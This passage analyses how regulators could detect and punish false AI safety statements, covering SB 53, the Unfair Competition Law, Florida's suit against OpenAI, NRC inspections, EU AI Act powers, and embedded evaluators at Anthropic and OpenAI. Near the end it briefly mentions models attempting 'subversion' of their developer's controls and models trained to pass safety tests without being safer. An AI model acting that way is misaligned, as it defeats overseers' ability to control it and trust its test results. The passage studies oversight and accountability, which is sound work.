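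Even if the state has described the subpoena replies accurately, they would not necessarily breach SB 53's ban, because an unhelpful answer can be true. The European Commission could try to fine a company for such an incomplete reply, but California has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

### What the general statute offers a prosecutor

The suit's two claims are that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that it created a public nuisance (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, and neither do the reports by Barmann, Johnson and NPR.

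The state could still rely on SB 53 in its detailed claims without citing it in the caption, because the Unfair Competition Law lets prosecutors sue over breaches of other laws. It is unclear whether the state has done so.

The general statute also forbids "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, and these give a prosecutor several advantages over SB 53.

| | SB 53's ban | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
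| Subject | Catastrophic risk and the safety framework | Almost any business practice |
| Test for a misleading statement | Materially false or misleading | Likely to deceive the public |
| Honest and reasonable mistakes | Excused | No express exception |
| Statements covered | Those since 1 January 2026 | Generally those in the four years before the lawsuit |
| Basic maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
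| Court order to stop the practice | Not provided | Available |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general, district attorneys, some other public lawyers, and people who have lost money or property |

In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that to prove a business practice "fraudulent," a plaintiff need only show that the public was likely to be deceived. Bonta would not have to prove that OpenAI lied or that anyone relied on what it said.

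Under the general statute, he also wouldn't have to prove that the statements concerned catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack, though serious, came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That argument should fail for statements about containing dangerous models, because SB 53 covers statements about the risk of such a disaster, whether or not one happens.

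At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty. California courts have counted violations generously. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and set the penalty at $1,250 for each violation. The total for OpenAI could be very large if a court counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, or tiny if it counted each blog post once.

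Bonta is also asking for a court order to stop the misleading claims and the unsafe tests. SB 53 does not provide for such an order. The nuisance claim supports the request to stop the tests because it concerns the danger itself, not only what OpenAI said about it.

The general statute covers only business practices, so OpenAI may argue that some of its statements were part of a public debate about AI. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It treated Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, because they were factual claims about the company's own operations and customers might rely on them. An AI company's claims about how it runs its tests seem similar.

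OpenAI could also argue that SB 53's good-faith exception protects it from claims under the Unfair Competition Law. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court held that plaintiffs cannot use that law to challenge conduct the legislature has permitted. OpenAI might say that SB 53 permits honest and reasonable mistakes about catastrophic risk. The state would answer that SB 53 only exempts such mistakes from one ban and expressly preserves other remedies. The state's reading seems stronger, and if courts accept it, the exception protects careful developers less than it appears to.

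### Florida's lawsuit and a private complaint

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, more than five months before California did. According to Fortune (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first state-led lawsuit against the company. His complaint mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. He alleges that the product encourages self-harm and violence and that OpenAI falsely assured users that it was safe. Few of those assurances would concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so California's ban would not cover most of them.

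The suit has ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The misrepresentation count is the closest to an accusation of lying. Florida's courts usually require proof that the speaker knew a statement was false and meant someone to act on it, and that someone did so and was harmed. This is much harder to prove than a breach of SB 53, which doesn't require that the speaker knew the statement was false or that anyone relied on it.

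Florida could lose that count and still win on its deceptive trade practices claims, which do not require the same proof. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for the reckless and wilful conduct alleged in the complaint.

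Four nonprofit groups have drawn up a broader case under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It opens with the July intrusion and other attacks by AI agents, then quotes the companies' warnings about AI. One is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". The groups accept these warnings as accurate and argue that the companies believe them but have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

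Private plaintiffs under this statute must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. Using a company's frank warnings as evidence against it also gives its lawyers another reason to tone them down.

### Anthropic's August risk report

In a November 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

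To show that an understatement in a risk report breached SB 53, the attorney general would first have to connect it with catastrophic risk. A court would probably accept that connection for an understatement about the speed of a company's research, because faster research leaves less time to find and fix a dangerous ability, and the company discussed that speed in a report about risk.

The error would also have to be material. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, and on 10 November the company announced that it had met that threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A reader trying to judge how close Anthropic was to the threshold in August would have wanted an accurate estimate, so a large understatement would probably be material, though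 a small one might not be.

The case would then depend on whether the good-faith exception applies. For example, a developer might report that AI has made its research 30% faster, and outside evaluators might later conclude that the true figure was 100%.

| How the developer reached its figure | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| It used a sensible method, explained the uncertainty and had no better evidence. | Excused |
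| It relied on a staff survey and never looked at its own records of how fast its models were improving. | Possible breach, because the estimate may not have been reasonable |
| It had two internal estimates, 30% and 100%, and published only the lower one. | Probable breach, because the omission made the figure misleading |

Which of these rows Anthropic falls in, if any, depends on what its staff had measured by August, what they believed and what they left out. METR's criticism alone is not enough to decide this. Under the nuclear rule, a materially wrong figure would be a breach in all three cases, and the developer's conduct would affect only the severity.

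## How would a regulator discover that a safety statement was false?

To show that a statement is false, a regulator needs evidence to compare it with, such as a test log, a witness's account or the equipment itself. The NRC has inspectors at every operating plant who can inspect the records that NRC rules require companies to keep. The AI authorities depend mostly on documents that developers write, employees who come forward and outside evaluators whom developers choose to admit.

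### Inspectors and required records at nuclear plants

The NRC stations two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, which comes to more than 100 inspectors across a little over 50 sites. Under 10 CFR 50.70, a company must give resident inspectors the same access to the plant that its regular employees have. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to.

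Suppose a utility tells the NRC that it tested an emergency pump on 3 March. An inspector can ask for the test record, then check it against the control room log, which should show the pump starting, and the door records, which should show the technician entering the pump room. To keep up a lie, the utility would need several false records that agree with one another. If the licence requires a test record, not having one is a violation regardless of what the utility told the NRC.

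A signed record is good evidence of a lie only if the signer knew what the signature was supposed to certify. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes an allegation that trainee reactor operators had signed for watches they had not completed. Investigators did not substantiate it, but found that people at the plant widely misunderstood what the rules required.

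Inspectors will also check less than they used to. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that would cut annual direct inspection hours by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the agency eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important parts into other procedures. In 2025 the agency had already begun steering inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each procedure.

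The NRC defends eliminating the procedures on the grounds that inspectors had found few problems using them. That is a reasonable argument about equipment but a weaker one about false records, since staff may falsify fewer records when they expect an inspector to look.

### Investigators and workers

When the NRC suspects deliberate wrongdoing, it can call in its Office of Investigations, which employs federal criminal investigators in four regional field offices. They can investigate licensees and their contractors and suppliers. In the year to September 2025 the office opened 90 cases, 11 of them about suspected material false statements. Another 34 were short inquiries to help NRC staff, with no specific allegation of wrongdoing.

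The office also opened 23 investigations into alleged discrimination, up from 11 in fiscal 2021. Discrimination here means punishing workers for raising safety concerns. Companies may be retaliating more, or workers may be more willing to complain. Protecting workers from retaliation matters for the accuracy rule because the only witness to a skipped test may be a colleague of the person who skipped it.

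Even so, the NRC may not catch a false statement in time. At Davis-Besse, it did not discover that FirstEnergy's answers were false until workers found the hole in the steel.

### What the states can check

| Authority | Information that arrives regularly or after an incident | What officials can demand | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Licence applications, test and event reports | Required records and access to the plant | The NRC's own inspectors |
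| California | Incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk | Documents, by subpoena | None required |
| New York | Incident reports, risk summaries and disclosure statements | Documents, by subpoena, and whatever the new office's rules add | None required |
| Illinois | Incident reports | Documents, by subpoena | Annual audits from 2028 |
| European Commission | Reports of serious incidents | Information and access to the model | The Commission's own evaluations |

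California's Office of Emergency Services can compare a developer's confidential summaries with its public reports. If the developer states publicly that it monitors all its test runs but gives a figure of 80% in the summary, one of the documents is wrong. But the developer writes both, so the comparison won't reveal an error that appears in both. SB 53 doesn't let the office visit the developer or test its models.

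The office's main work is disaster response, but it now employs at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen, who previously helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53.

The attorney general can subpoena internal messages and raw test results, which would probably reveal more than a routine inspection. However, the office needs a reason to start an investigation, and its dispute with OpenAI about what the company handed over shows how slow the process can be. A subpoena also recovers only what the company kept, and SB 53's retention rule would not stop a developer from deleting its raw test logs.

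That makes employees especially important. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law, including by making a forbidden false statement. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' disclosures every year.

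The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a fault in the monitoring program would probably qualify, but a press officer who sees an executive change "most runs" to "all runs" would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could make false statements easier to spot by standardising what developers report. Suppose it required every developer to use the same method to calculate the share of test runs it monitors. If five developers reported about 80% and a sixth reported 100%, officials would know to question the sixth first. That developer might have better monitoring, but it would have to explain how.

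In Illinois, an auditor with access to test logs could discover that a company never ran a test it claims to have run, which is close to what an NRC inspector does with a pump record. Two likely weaknesses of these audits are that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and that a developer may release several models between annual audits.

### What the European Commission can check

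Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, a power that no American state has. It can do so if the information it has requested is not enough to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate the most serious risks. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives a false answer.

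If a developer tells the Commission that its model refuses to help make nerve agents, the Commission's experts can check by asking the model for help. Testing works much less well for claims about the past. A test in December cannot show whether the company ran a promised test in March, or how many of its internal runs it monitored. The Commission needs records or witnesses to check those claims, and the Act's rules on models don't let it station officials in a developer's offices.

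In the EU, too, the regulator may learn of false statements from employees. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to give outsiders internal access without being legally required to. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

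METR's access to Anthropic looks similar to that of NRC resident inspectors, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily, whereas a nuclear company cannot make the inspectors leave.

Anthropic has given up some control over what METR publishes. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. According to the review, Anthropic had the right to veto it but did not do so or redact anything. Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators now in its offices publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

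Anthropic can still redact evidence, and has done so heavily. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

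OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study how AI models behave. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a government.

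Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

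Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of access to messages seriously limits anyone checking a public statement, because messages are where an evaluator would most likely learn that engineers had warned a manager the statement was wrong.

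### Testing a public claim from the inside

An evaluator with enough access can test what a company has told the public. In August Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version of the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, but the company added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

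On that indicator, the public sentence was literally true. It is harder to say whether it misled readers by leaving out the doubt, and only someone who had seen both versions could have raised that question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

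Such reviews can also lead to corrections without a regulator's involvement. After examining Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version and planned another review if the changes affected its opinion.

A regulator could use an evaluator's work, although none of these arrangements requires the evaluator to share it. A published finding can give the attorney general a reason to investigate, and officials can learn roughly what to ask for from a note that the company redacted important evidence. A confidentiality agreement does not normally block a subpoena, so California could seek the unredacted report from the company or the evaluator. The European Commission could request it from the company under Article 91.

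The evaluator's report would not prove the case by itself, since the company could dispute the method and the state would probably need the original logs or the evaluators' testimony. But the report could weaken the company's good-faith defence. Once METR has told a company that a claim is wrong and shown why, the company will struggle to argue that it repeated the claim honestly and reasonably.

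OpenAI's attestations could matter for a similar reason. If OpenAI formally confirmed to Apollo that its models had never tried to disable their monitoring, it would be making a statement about how it manages risk. SB 53's ban would probably cover that statement if the subject was serious enough to count as catastrophic risk.

Prosecutors have a reason to be careful about using evaluators' findings as evidence. If every critical finding led to a subpoena, companies could restrict or end the evaluators' access, and the public would lose the findings too. NRC inspectors don't face this problem because their access is compulsory.

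### Why a claim must be specific

Even an inspector with complete access cannot disprove a statement that has no definite meaning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies because the companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

Companies' safety frameworks vary a good deal in this respect.

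| Commitment in the framework | What would prove a claim of compliance false |
|---|---|
| xAI (2025): the model answers fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", such as requests for help with biological weapons. | Test logs showing that it answered one in ten |
| Anthropic (2024): full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. | Records showing a fivefold increase and no new tests |
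| Google: new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". | Records showing no new evaluation, and a court's agreement that the increase was material |

If xAI claimed to have met its target but its logs recorded 12 answers to 100 restricted queries, the attorney general would have little need for an expert to show that the claim was false, though the parties might still argue about which queries counted as restricted. Anthropic's commitment is slightly less definite than it looks, because effective compute is an estimate. Google's commitment leaves the most room for argument, because the company can concede every fact about an update and still deny that the increase was material.

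A measurable target can still be weak. The same xAI framework allowed a dishonesty rate of just under half on a test of whether models lie under pressure. A ban on false statements could stop xAI from lying about whether it met that target, but could not make the target stricter.

The four claims that Apollo is testing at OpenAI differ in the same way. One is that models have not attempted "subversion" during internal use, meaning attempts to undermine their developer's controls. A single clear transcript of such an attempt would disprove it. Another is that "strong" evaluations do not elicit subversion. If Apollo's tests elicited it, that would cast serious doubt on the claim, but if they didn't, critics could reply that the tests were not strong enough.

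### Room to revise

Specific promises have drawbacks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for testing at least every three months. The following year, the company disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The deadline made the lapse easy to identify, and the revision was sensible. Under SB 53, though, a three-day delay like this could count as a violation of a company's framework.

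Another reason for flexibility is that a test developers named in January may be useless by June because every new model passes it. Cotra also warns that training may have taught models to do well on safety tests without making them safer. A company required to keep using a discredited test would produce accurate reports of little value.

Ziosi and co-authors call this an "evidence dilemma" in their Carnegie Endowment report. Acting too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting can leave the public exposed. They support SB 53's approach, which trusts companies to design their own practices and gives governments the means to verify them. They say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape California's policy for years. They also recommend that the state strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information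 about serious incidents.

The "trust but verify" approach works only if developers, who are free to design their own frameworks, have to make them verifiable. A state could leave the content to each developer but require every important commitment to include a number, a date or a named action. Developers could still revise these commitments, as SB 53 already allows, by publishing the change and their reasons. Officials would judge each claim of compliance against the version in force when the developer made the claim.

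A developer could abuse that freedom by lowering a target it was about to miss. The published reasons would at least show the public what had changed, and the ban would cover those reasons too. If the developer blamed a flawed test but had really changed the target because its new model failed, its internal messages could prove the explanation false.
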